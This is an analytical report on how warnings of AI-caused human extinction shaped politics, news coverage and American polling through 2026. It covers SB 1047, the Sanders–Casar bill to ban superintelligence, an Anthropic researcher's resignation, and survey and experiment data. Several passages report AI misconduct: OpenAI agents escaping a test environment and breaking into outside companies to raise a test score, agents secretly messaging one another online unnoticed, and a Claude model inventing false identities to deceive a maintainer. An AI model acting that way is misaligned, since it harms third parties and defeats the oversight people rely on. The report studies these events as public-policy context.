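Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, read out the sentence about extinction in her annual address to the European Parliament on 13 September 2023. She credited it to hundreds of leading AI developers, academics and experts, and proposed an international panel on AI modelled on the one for climate change. She cited no book. Her speech shows that extinction had become a respectable subject in official language, but it did not start Europe's effort to regulate AI. The European Union was already negotiating its AI Act, which the Commission had proposed in 2021 to address quite different dangers,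 such as unfair decisions about jobs and credit. In November 2023 the British government held a summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries and the European Union acknowledged that the most advanced AI could do catastrophic harm.

### From statements to bills

California's SB 1047 was the first serious attempt to pass an American law based on this worry. State senator Scott Wiener introduced it in February 2024, and the political arm of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored it. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut the model down, and take care to prevent "critical harms", such as mass deaths from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack.

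Superintelligence was not among those harms, which were closer to the dangers in Hendrycks's survey than to Bostrom's. Hinton, Bengio and Russell supported the bill because they feared losing control of AI, but Wiener could defend it to legislators who thought that idea absurd. OpenAI, Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun opposed it. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, whatever people used them for, and so could give the public a false sense of security. A year later he signed a milder law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

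In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute returned to superintelligence by name, with a statement calling for its prohibition. The statement was new mostly because of who signed it. Prince Harry, the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser, joined Bengio, Hinton and Russell. The statement listed extinction last among its concerns, after others such as unemployment and lost freedoms, so a conservative nationalist and a Democratic diplomat could sign it for different reasons. No government acted on it at the time, but public figures from both parties had now endorsed a ban on superintelligence.

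### The summer of 2026

Security incidents at AI labs then pushed the claim further. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI revealed on 21 July that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and broken into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a higher score on a security test. Sam Altman said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". OpenAI paused its model training, and Altman later said the industry might have to pace development so that society had time to prepare. Anthropic announced its own security incidents about a week later.

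On 28 July employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported on the statement, and Willison later counted 1,324 signatories. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

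As Nolan describes it, the signatories wanted only the means to slow AI down if that ever became necessary, not an immediate slowdown. But they were asking the government to prepare to restrain the organizations they worked for or, in some cases, ran.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went much further on 3 September, when they announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban, and noted that OpenAI released its newest model, Astra, the same day. A much weaker House bill, the Stop Rogue AI Act, also appeared that day. Common Dreams reported that the bill, from a Democrat and a Republican, would have a federal standards agency write voluntary guidelines for deploying AI agents safely.

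The case for the ban rested on the summer's incidents. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders said that more than 1,000 OpenAI agents had found their own way onto the internet and sent one another tens of thousands of secret messages, including "We should obey collective". It added that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice, and that the big companies had promised to stop if their technology advanced faster than their safeguards. The announcement doesn't mention Russell or Bostrom, whose *Superintelligence* had warned of the technology twelve years earlier.

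### Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X on 8 September that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge quantities of text. He wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", and that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He insisted that this was not a marketing stunt and that executives and senior researchers chose sensible-sounding words for the press but expressed fear in private.

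Replies from Coxon's colleagues made the story bigger. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research. Hubinger wrote that Coxon was correct and gave his own estimate of a more than 10 percent chance that AI would kill all humans within the next decade. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's work on overseeing advanced models, wrote that more senior employees tended to be more worried. A third safety researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

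Newport wrote in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* that these replies were more shocking than the resignation, because former employees had said such things before. He was right. A man who has just resigned in protest has reason to put things strongly, but Hubinger was still employed to solve the problem when he said publicly that his company was not clearly on track to do so.

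The next evening, 9 September, Victoria Derbyshire of the BBC's *Newsnight* asked Hinton about the estimate. He answered that 10 percent seemed "a not unreasonable estimate", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026). Derbyshire replied, "Wow. Oh my god." The clip spread widely. A fuller account on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), *“AI教父”辛顿* ("'Godfather of AI' Hinton", 2026), reports that Hinton also said nobody knew how to make a proper estimate, because people had never dealt with a technology that might soon be cleverer than they were, but that 1 percent would be a silly figure. He had once expected it might happen in 30 to 50 years, then in 10 to 20, and now in perhaps ten or less.

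The claim changed within days as people retold it. Phoenix credited the figure of more than 10 percent to Coxon, although it was Hubinger's. The newsletter writer Hopkins (2026), in *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk*, described Hubinger as Coxon's boss, but Coxon worked on pretraining and Hubinger led a different kind of work. Ball wrote that Hinton endorsed "greater than 10 per cent", but Semafor reported him saying 10 percent. These errors are small, but all three make the warning sound more authoritative or more extreme. Short reports also left out Hinton's admission that nobody can calculate the number, which was the part most worth keeping.

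Paul Christiano, who had long expected AI to develop fairly gradually and turn out safe, also issued a warning that week. He saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon, and wrote that most people could die. Semafor reported that he was joining the safety team of OpenAI's nonprofit to reduce the danger. His change of mind is more informative than another warning from someone who had always been worried, though he gave no new calculation.

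### What politicians did with it

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, describes a quick response from politicians in several parties. Within about two days, the Republican senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell". In Britain, a former Treasury minister wanted a multinational treaty on superintelligence, and a Labour MP proposed a ban on developing out-of-control models. Lichtenberg also lists Sanders, but Sanders had announced his bill five days before Coxon resigned. Coxon therefore did not cause the bill, though he gave it a much larger audience.

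Sanders held a briefing with AI experts for fellow senators on 16 September, and he and Casar unveiled the bill a week later. Besides the ban, it would pause the development of the most advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Companies would then have to submit their plans to the department before building such a system and get its approval before releasing it. A person who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and a company could face what the sponsors call the corporate death penalty. The government would also seek treaties to stop anyone from building superintelligence elsewhere.

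The bill's sponsors, Sanders and Casar, define superintelligence far more loosely than Bostrom does. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their summary of the bill, includes any system that shows, or could easily be modified to show, abilities that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. A system that only matches people across many tasks is closer to AGI. Early news stories obscured this by describing a ban on systems that exceed human ability, which sounds more distant.

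The bill's alternative test is closer to Carlsmith's account. It covers any AI able to plan and carry out "the disempowerment of humanity", including by overthrowing or undermining the American government. A system could meet this test if it were very good at hacking and persuasion, even if it were poor at much else.

Casar also pointed to a ban on systems with "precursor" traits. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists some of them: the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions. Read literally, the deception trait would cover models already in use, since Claude Mythos 5 invented false identities to fool a software maintainer that July. Lawmakers might therefore ban a commercial product while thinking they were voting against a hypothetical machine. The sponsors may want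 that, or the department might interpret the traits narrowly, but the word "superintelligence" in the title gives no sign that the ban could cover current products.

Some employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) quotes Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, speaking only for himself. He thought the most likely outcome of the present course was "an existential catastrophe for humanity". His claim is stronger than Bostrom's "plausible default outcome" and far stronger than the 10 percent figure that had shocked Derbyshire. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, of OpenAI's safety staff, said only that superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and that nobody should be playing such games.

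The Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns on the same dangers, praised the sponsors but did not endorse the ban and asked for "a more measured approach". The bill had little chance in a Republican-majority Congress and had not become law by early December. Two possible candidates for president in 2028 offered milder plans. Governor Wes Moore of Maryland announced his in the same week, and Newsom had just ordered California to speed up a law on independent oversight of AI companies.

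The senator used the idea of superintelligence to argue for a ban, while President Trump used it to argue that America should get the technology first. At the United Nations that week, Trump repeated his opposition to a "globalist scheme to control" AI and said he preferred the term superintelligence because "artificial" made it sound fake. "Whoever wins superintelligence wins," he told the assembly, and he promised that America would stay ahead of China. This is close to Bostrom's idea of a decisive strategic advantage, but Trump left out Bostrom's concern that the winner might be the machine.

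Jensen Huang, the head of the chip-maker Nvidia, complained in September that Hinton's predictions were all wrong and that his figure rested on neither science nor research. Hinton replied in a *Guardian* interview, which DoNews' *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* ("Hinton hits back at Jensen Huang") summarised in October. He put the risk of extinction over the coming decades at 10 to 20 percent, but said he was not making a prediction and wanted to convey that something extremely serious might happen. He said nobody would get into a car after hearing that it had a 10 percent chance of overturning.

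Huang sells the chips that AI companies depend on, but he is right that nobody measured the number, and Hinton had said as much on *Newsnight*. The car comparison obscures this, because an engineer can count how often a model of car overturns, but nobody has a record of superintelligences to count. It does illustrate Hinton's main point that a person can decide the risk is too high without knowing whether it is 5 or 20 percent. *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by mid-October Hinton had also joined 400 scientists who called for a global body to contain AI. In November, just after Anthropic's shares had gone on sale to the public, Channel 4 News ran an interview with him titled *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming* (Kennedy, 2026).

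### Why did people listen to employees?

Ball is right that the argument was old, and more eminent people than Coxon had already resigned over it. Lichtenberg compares how many views earlier resignation posts received. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, complaining that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products", his post drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026 with a warning that the world was in peril, and his post drew about a million views in two days. Coxon's post had drawn more than 150 million by the afternoon of 10 September, according to Forlini (2026).

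These view counts record how often X displayed a post, and one person can account for several views. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, wrote that the posts "reached more than 100 million people overnight", but view counts can't show how many people saw them. Coxon's view count is still about 25 times Leike's, a difference far too large for repeat viewing to explain.

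Employees' inside knowledge is part of the explanation. Outsiders who call AI dangerous are interpreting published work, but Coxon and Hubinger could report facts that outsiders could not check: that colleagues were frightened, that they said less in public than in private, and that the company had no finished plan. An employee is a good witness on those points. Inside knowledge gives much weaker support to a probability of extinction within ten years, because that depends on machines nobody has built and on what governments do. Hubinger gave no calculation for his figure. News reports tended to present both kinds of statement with the same authority, and Ball complained of the prevailing assumption about the people making the technology that "surely they know best".

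Employees also seemed to be speaking against their own interests. Critics had long suspected companies of exaggerating their products' power to raise their own value, and Anthropic's coming share sale invited that suspicion. Coxon had an unusually good answer, because he told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left two months before any of his equity would have vested. He therefore had nothing to gain from a higher share price. His answer doesn't cover colleagues who stayed, and it shows only that he was sincere.

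The audience had also changed. When Hinton left Google in May 2023, ChatGPT was five months old and most people had no complaint about the industry. By September 2026, many Americans were angry about data centres, the warehouses of computers that AI runs on, and worried about their electricity bills. Lichtenberg reports that surveys found opinion turning against the centres in February and March 2026, about when Sharma resigned. Local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth some $130 billion in the first three months of that year. The Republican governor of Texas and the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, who had both welcomed the industry, moved to restrict it over the summer. People who already disliked a nearby data centre had a reason to share a post that made its owners look reckless. They had also just read about OpenAI's agents escaping, which made an out-of-control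 machine easier to picture than in 2014.

Luck may have contributed too. Lichtenberg draws on the availability cascade, described by the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, then repeat it, so others hear it more often. He pairs this with the information cascade, in which people sensibly copy others instead of trusting their own judgement.

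An information cascade can start from very little evidence, as a simple model with invented numbers shows. Suppose the danger is as likely as not to be real, and anyone who studies the question reaches the right answer 60 percent of the time. People announce their views one after another. If the first two say the danger is real, the third should agree even if her own study points the other way. Each of their opinions multiplies the odds of danger by 1.5 and hers divides them by 1.5, which leaves odds of 1.5 to 1, or a 60 percent chance that the danger is real. Everyone after her reasons the same way, so a thousand endorsements can rest on two opinions. The crowd ends up wrong about 31 percent of the time, which is little better than the 40 percent for one person studying the question alone.

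Kuran and Sunstein's theory of cascades fits the public better than it fits Hubinger and Marks, who had studied the problem professionally. But the two worked in the same building and had read the same literature, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between strangers would be. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the 150 million views are not evidence for or against the claim that AI will kill people.

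Axios called the warnings "impossible to validate or appraise" but thought it reckless to ignore people who had seen unreleased models. Forlini objected that Coxon left readers anxious without telling them what to do. This was a little unfair to Coxon, who ended by asking his former colleagues to call for different conditions and, according to Hopkins, was hopeful that American companies could agree to slow down together. But the objection applied to most of the coverage, which gave far more space to the number than to any remedy.

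### How much AI news is about catastrophe?

Counts of AI news coverage from earlier years show that doom was far less dominant than it seemed in September 2026. The largest count, *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), covers 42,853 English-language articles about AI, published by 168 news sites in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. The researchers used the language model GPT-4o to find every article that mentioned a harm or risk, summarise each one, and sort the summaries into categories that two of them had developed by hand from a sample of 1,060.

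The model found harms or risks in 16,312 articles. The table gives the share of those articles that mentioned each kind. An article could count in several rows.

| Kind of risk | Examples | Share of articles reporting harms |
|---|---|---|
| Societal | Lost jobs, election misinformation | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related | Privacy violations, discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive | Over-reliance on AI, damage to mental health | 14.2% |
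| Content safety | Abusive or violent material | 8.3% |
| Existential | Human extinction, loss of control | 7.2% |
| Environmental | Energy and water use | 1.9% |

Existential risk appeared in about 7 percent of the articles that reported harms. Economic risks appeared in 25.3 percent of them, and privacy and discrimination in about 13 percent each, roughly twice the share for existential risk. Among all 42,853 articles, many of which were neutral or enthusiastic, existential risk appeared in about 2.8 percent.

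The category was also broad, and a stricter definition would have produced a smaller share. It included war and the use of nuclear weapons after a loss of control, and it counted articles that mentioned extinction only in passing.

GPT-4o's sorting scored only 0.60 out of 1 on a standard measure of accuracy across all categories, and the researchers judged about 15 percent of its labels in the sample to be plainly wrong. They therefore kept only the six categories in which the model had found at least 70 percent of the cases that people found, which limits how far off the result can be. Even sizable errors would leave existential cases far from dominating the news. If the model missed three in ten existential cases and never added a false one, the true share would be about 7.2 ÷ 0.7, or just over 10 percent. If it missed none but four in ten of its labels were wrong, the share would be about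 4 percent.

Outlets that a media-rating site placed on the right mentioned existential risk in 9.1 percent of their articles about harms, compared with 6.8 percent for those on the left. By region, the share was highest in Europe and the Middle East, at 9 percent, and lowest in Africa. These differences are small compared with the gap between coverage of existential and societal risks, which held in every region.

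*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), by the same three researchers, looked more closely at six countries, examining 12,385 articles reporting harms in the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa over the same period. This time GPT-4o agreed with human coders much better, scoring 0.90. But the coding scheme has no separate category for extinction, which it places under the safety, failures and limitations of AI systems, along with ordinary faults such as a chatbot whose safeguards break easily. That category appeared in 20 percent of American articles, so extinction must have appeared in fewer. Socioeconomic and environmental harms appeared in 37.3 percent, and misuse by malicious people in 31.1 percent.

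Within that category, left-leaning American outlets concentrated on AI's shortcomings, such as its lack of a real moral compass, while right-leaning outlets wrote more about dangerous abilities, including the chance that AI might annihilate humankind. This agrees with the larger study and may help to explain why Bannon and Cruz took up the subject as readily as Sanders. The two studies have the same authors, cover the same period and draw on the same article database, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

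Both samples also leave out a lot of news coverage. For the larger study, the researchers narrowed more than 1.2 million links to 163,314 from rated national news sites, but could read only about a quarter of those because of paywalls and dead pages. Subscription newspapers, which employ many of the specialist reporters, are therefore probably under-represented. All the articles are in English, even those from countries where most people read the news in another language.

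These studies do not support the belief that doom dominated AI news in the period they cover, but they don't show that people imagined its prominence either. Counting articles gives a front-page story the same weight as a forgotten one, regardless of how many people read each. Extinction also makes a memorable headline, so readers may remember it long after they have forgotten several articles about privacy.

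An average can also hide short bursts. In a hypothetical country, newspapers publish 100 articles about AI harms in each of the larger study's 34 months. Five of them mention extinction in an ordinary month, but 40 do in each of the two months around a famous open letter. The overall share is 240 out of 3,400, or 7.1 percent, almost exactly the study's worldwide figure. For someone who followed the news only in those two months, 40 percent of the articles about AI harms would have mentioned extinction.

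The coverage in September 2026 may have been a burst of that kind, or the start of a lasting change. The samples end nearly two years before Coxon's post and predate the escapes of that summer, the data-centre protests and the first bill to ban superintelligence. To test for a lasting change, researchers would need to apply the same method to articles from the months before and after the resignation, preferably with a separate category for extinction and a measure of how many people read each article.

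## What does the public believe, and has the framing changed it?

Most Americans now tell pollsters that AI might destroy humanity, but few name AI among the issues that matter most to them. The fear was already widespread in April 2023, about four months after ChatGPT's release. It faded during 2024 and came back in 2025, and by September 2026 it was much more common among liberals than conservatives. Experiments show that a warning makes people somewhat more worried just after they read it. There is much less evidence that the works usually cited for this concern changed public opinion.

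### The same question since 2023

Our World in Data notes that pollsters seldom repeat a question about AI often enough to show a trend. The polling company YouGov is a partial exception. Since 2023 it has asked Americans how concerned they are, if at all, about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race".

| Date of poll | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 46% |
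| 7–11 April 2023 | 46% |
| 20 November 2023 | 43% |
| 27 November–3 December 2024 | 36% |
| March 2025 | 37% |
| June 2025 | 43% |

YouGov (2023) first put the question to 20,810 adults. Critics suspected that the two questions before it had frightened people, since one asked about AI overtaking human intelligence and the other mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity". So YouGov asked again a few days later without those two questions, and again got 46 percent.

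Later samples were smaller. YouGov (2023) surveyed 1,989 people in November 2023, and MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI* reports 1,110 respondents for the late 2024 poll. A sample of about 1,100 has a margin of error of around 4 points, so the fall from 46 to 36 percent is almost certainly real, and the rise from 37 to 43 percent is probably real too.

Concern fell during 2024, even though *Science* published the warning by Bengio and his co-authors that year and California debated SB 1047. The rise in 2025 is harder to interpret, because *AI 2027* came out that April but people were already becoming more negative about AI in general. YouGov (2025) found that the share expecting AI to have a negative effect on society grew from 34 percent in December 2024 to 40 percent in March, before *AI 2027* appeared, and reached 47 percent in June.

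The biggest change since then is the gap that has opened between liberals and conservatives. In 2023, 42 percent of liberals and 45 percent of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity. By September 2026, the figures were 61 and 44 percent, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*.

The gap had probably begun to open before that month's warnings. In February and March 2026, YouGov asked about "a technology" ending the human race, without naming AI, and found 46 percent of Democrats and 37 percent of Republicans concerned. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) describes a similar change in confidence that AI would act in the public interest. In late 2024, 56 percent of Democrats and 45 percent of Republicans were confident. By August 2026, 44 percent of Democrats and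 56 percent of Republicans were, though the overall figure had barely moved.

Party loyalty may explain much of this. President Trump has made winning the AI race a national goal, and people who distrust him may have come to distrust AI as well. This is a guess, but the books alone can't explain the pattern, since conservatives could read them too.

In Britain, YouGov (2023) reported a 10-point rise in the share of people who saw AI as a top threat to human survival, after six years of tracking. By then, the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction had made headlines and ChatGPT had become famous, so the poll cannot show which caused the rise. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported growing worry again in September 2026, after a week of warnings.

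### What the polls of September 2026 asked

Several American polls followed Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 8 September. Public First polled 2,064 adults online for *Politico* from 13 to 15 September about the risk that advanced AI would destroy humanity. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17 percent called the risk "almost certain", 20 percent "significant" and 26 percent moderate, while 22 percent saw a very small risk or none.

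On 18 September CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll of adults published on 30 September, 38 percent were very concerned and 35 percent somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival.

The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June, before the resignation. It asked them whether AI was likely to cause human extinction and which two issues mattered most to them.

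| Answer | Poll | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned that AI could potentially threaten human survival | Quinnipiac, September 2026 | 73% |
| At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | *Politico*, September 2026 | 63% |
| A significant risk, or almost certain | *Politico*, September 2026 | 37% |
| Human extinction because of AI is likely | The Argument, May–June 2026 | 27% |
| Almost certain | *Politico*, September 2026 | 17% |
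| AI is one of my two top issues | The Argument, May–June 2026 | 6% |

A writer can make the public look alarmed by quoting the 73 percent figure or calm by quoting the 6 percent figure.

People gave similar answers three years before Quinnipiac's poll, so its figure may not be a result of the September scare. In an August 2023 YouGov poll reported in WIOD's *Poll* (2023), 75 percent of Democrats and 78 percent of Republicans believed that AI could someday threaten the existence of the human race. Poll questions that use words such as "could" and "potentially" are easy to agree with.

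"Concerned" is also ambiguous, because people may be concerned that extinction is likely or that it would be terrible, even if unlikely. In its second poll of April 2023, YouGov asked about nine possible causes of extinction, and AI came fifth, behind nuclear weapons, world war, pandemics and climate change. A quarter of Americans were concerned about an alien invasion. More people were concerned about AI ending humanity (46 percent) than about humanity ending at all (43 percent), which is inconsistent because AI is only one possible cause. YouGov attributed this to the conjunction fallacy, in which a specific event seems more likely than a general one that includes it. Naming AI as the cause in a poll question therefore probably increases the concern people report.

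The 73 percent may not all fear the danger that Bostrom and Russell wrote about. When Quinnipiac asked which worried them more, 52 percent chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33 percent chose autonomous AI agents. Many respondents may have been picturing a terrorist or dictator using AI rather than a superintelligence with its own goals.

Some members of the public are more pessimistic than almost all the experts. If the 17 percent who answered "almost certain" meant it literally, they are far more pessimistic than Hinton, and among the standard sources, only Yudkowsky and Soares come close to agreeing with them.

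Headlines made the *Politico* result sound more dramatic. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) described an estimate of risk as fear. Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) went further, though there is a majority only if the 26 percent who called the risk moderate are counted.

The Argument's headline, by contrast, understates concern by saying that voters "don't care." In its poll, 25 percent of voters thought extinction likely but did not name AI among their top two issues. They made up more than nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely. A voter who can name only two issues may well pick prices and health care even if she worries about AI, especially if she sees nothing she can do about it.

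Answers about policy also depend on the choices offered. When *Politico*'s pollsters offered two options, 48 percent wanted to pause AI development and 31 percent to continue it. Quinnipiac offered four, and 30 percent chose to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47 percent preferred to slow down. CBS News also found more support for slowing AI than for stopping it. Independent safety standards were more popular than any of these options, with 86 percent in favour even if the standards delayed development.

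The gap between the parties varied between polls. Seventy percent of Kamala Harris's voters and 60 percent of Trump's saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), which reported a poll taken a few days later, found a wider gap on AI's risks in general, which 53 percent of Democrats and 29 percent of Republicans called very serious.

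### What frightening headlines do

The best experiments on extinction warnings were designed to test whether the warnings distract people from present harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three of them, run online in 2024 with 10,800 people in total. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

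Each experiment had four groups. One read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. Another read five about present dangers such as bias and misinformation, a third read five about AI's benefits, and the control group read none. The headlines were real ones that ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the *New York Times*, so that they would differ in subject but not in how they were written.

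Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome. After the first experiment, Hoes and Gilardi realised that this question mixed up how likely an outcome was with how bad it would be, so they added separate questions about its likelihood within ten years and its impact. The table shows how much the extinction headlines changed the ratings, compared with reading nothing. An asterisk marks a result that remained statistically significant after a correction for testing many hypotheses. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 in advance, so three or four would be expected to look significant by chance.

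| Rating | February 2024 | May 2024 | June 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential catastrophe (1 to 5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause present harms (1 to 5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of present harms (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harms (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made catastrophe seem only slightly more plausible. A rise of 0.28 is 7 percent of the scale's range. Ratings of present harms also rose slightly or hardly moved, except that in May, people who had read about extinction thought present harms would matter less. That result narrowly missed significance after the correction, and the larger experiment in June did not reproduce it. In June, people in every group still thought AI more likely to cause present harms than a catastrophe.

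The paper's title is a little stronger than these mixed results support. Hoes is more careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" reduce attention to present ones.

Participants saw five headlines in one sitting, so the experiments cannot show whether the effect would build up over months of coverage or be gone the next day. Participants also rated each risk separately, so they could worry about one without worrying less about another, whereas an editor has to choose which risk to put on the front page. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but notes that they leave open what happens to funding and to regulators' attention. The headlines also don't contain the arguments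 of the standard sources, so the experiments don't show how a reader of Bostrom or Russell would respond.

### Before and after a talk

One survey comes closer to testing the effect of a standard source. On 11 March 2026 Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, then had a longer conversation with the physicist Greg Kestin, who raised objections, and took questions. Kestin and Soares (*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 2026) asked the audience before and after the event how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power. About 180 people attended, and 89 answered both times.

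Using the middle of each band, the average estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent, and 54 of the 89 people gave the same answer twice. The median answer rose from the 40–60 percent band to the 60–80 percent band, which overstates the change because the bands are wide. The 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject changed most; nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it.

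The audience was unusual because its members had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title and arrived with a median estimate of about 50 percent, compared with 5 percent among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023. In the survey, they were also told to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. Soares co-wrote both the book and the study, which had no comparison group, and some people may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker.

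Before the talk, people who already knew the arguments well were not significantly more worried than newcomers. If reading this literature reliably made people more afraid, they should have been more worried. But newcomers who go to such a talk are probably more worried than newcomers who stay at home, which could hide an effect of the reading.

Shorter material can also have an immediate effect. In a pilot experiment by Wilson, people spent an average of three minutes on educational material about catastrophic AI risks, and 79 percent then reported being more concerned. This is weaker evidence than measuring their concern before and after, because asking people whether they have changed their minds invites them to say yes. Another experiment, reported in *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid*, suggests that vivid stories may raise concern, particularly if they put a human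 face on the danger.

### Does fear of extinction make people act?

People can become more worried about AI without acting on it. The Centre for Future Generations' *From catastrophic to concrete*, written with the Seismic Foundation and Blue State, argues that campaigners who want the public to act should talk about risks other than extinction. In a test on 1,063 people, messages about AI's risks to jobs and to children had the most potential to mobilise them, while messages about existential risk had the least in every demographic group.

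The paper gives three reasons: people avoid thinking about death, they find it hard to imagine exponential growth, and they struggle to connect a story about the whole species with their own lives. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a forum post that defends the paper, adds that if everybody dies there is "no survivor to root for". Its author still considers catastrophic risk important and objects only to opening with it.

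The post also cites a Seismic survey of more than 10,000 people in five countries, in which concern about losing control of AI fell from 67 to 36 percent in two years, despite more talk of existential risk. YouGov's polling of Americans never showed so steep a fall, and their concern had begun to recover by June 2025. The post also considers what people do, noting that town meetings about data centres have had to move outdoors to fit everyone in, and that a single dispute in a small town can draw more people than the largest AI safety protest. This comparison is telling, although it is easier to turn out against a data centre, which has a specific site and a planning hearing, than against superintelligence.

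By April 2026, campaigners had only recently begun to address the wider public. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that wealthy donors had spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade to persuade elite institutions to take existential risk seriously. It said groups such as ControlAI were now turning to online video makers.

The huge reaction to Coxon's post five months later need not contradict the message test, which compared written messages and could not reproduce a frightened employee giving up his job just after AI agents had escaped from a laboratory. The reaction in September showed that extinction can hold the public's attention when the right person raises it at the right time, but not that ordinary people were organising. The Argument's 6 percent dates from before the resignation, so repeating the question would be a good way to find out whether voters now give AI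 a higher priority.

Who delivers the warning also matters. Engagious (2026) tested an argument that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned about it. Liberals found it fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Respondents supported all six policies tested, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Campaigners may therefore be able to win support for regulating AI without convincing people that it could kill everyone.

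Quinnipiac found that 74 percent of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Yet about half of *Politico*'s respondents thought that leaders who warned of extinction were sincere, and only 26 percent thought the warnings were marketing. People can evidently distrust AI executives and still believe their warnings.

### What has changed people's minds?

Much of the public's unease about AI grew before September 2026 and concerned daily life. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reported in March that 55 percent of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, 11 points more than a year earlier. At the end of September, after three weeks of warnings about extinction, Quinnipiac put the figure at 53 percent. The warnings may have raised fear of catastrophe, but the share of Americans expecting harm in their daily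 lives barely changed.

Jobs are a large part of the public's unease about AI. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 71 percent of Americans expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64 percent in 2024. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) reported that the share of employed people concerned that AI might make their jobs obsolete rose from 21 percent in April 2025 to 30 percent in March 2026. Gallup (2026) found that attitudes toward AI had worsened after two years of improvement, most sharply among young adults.

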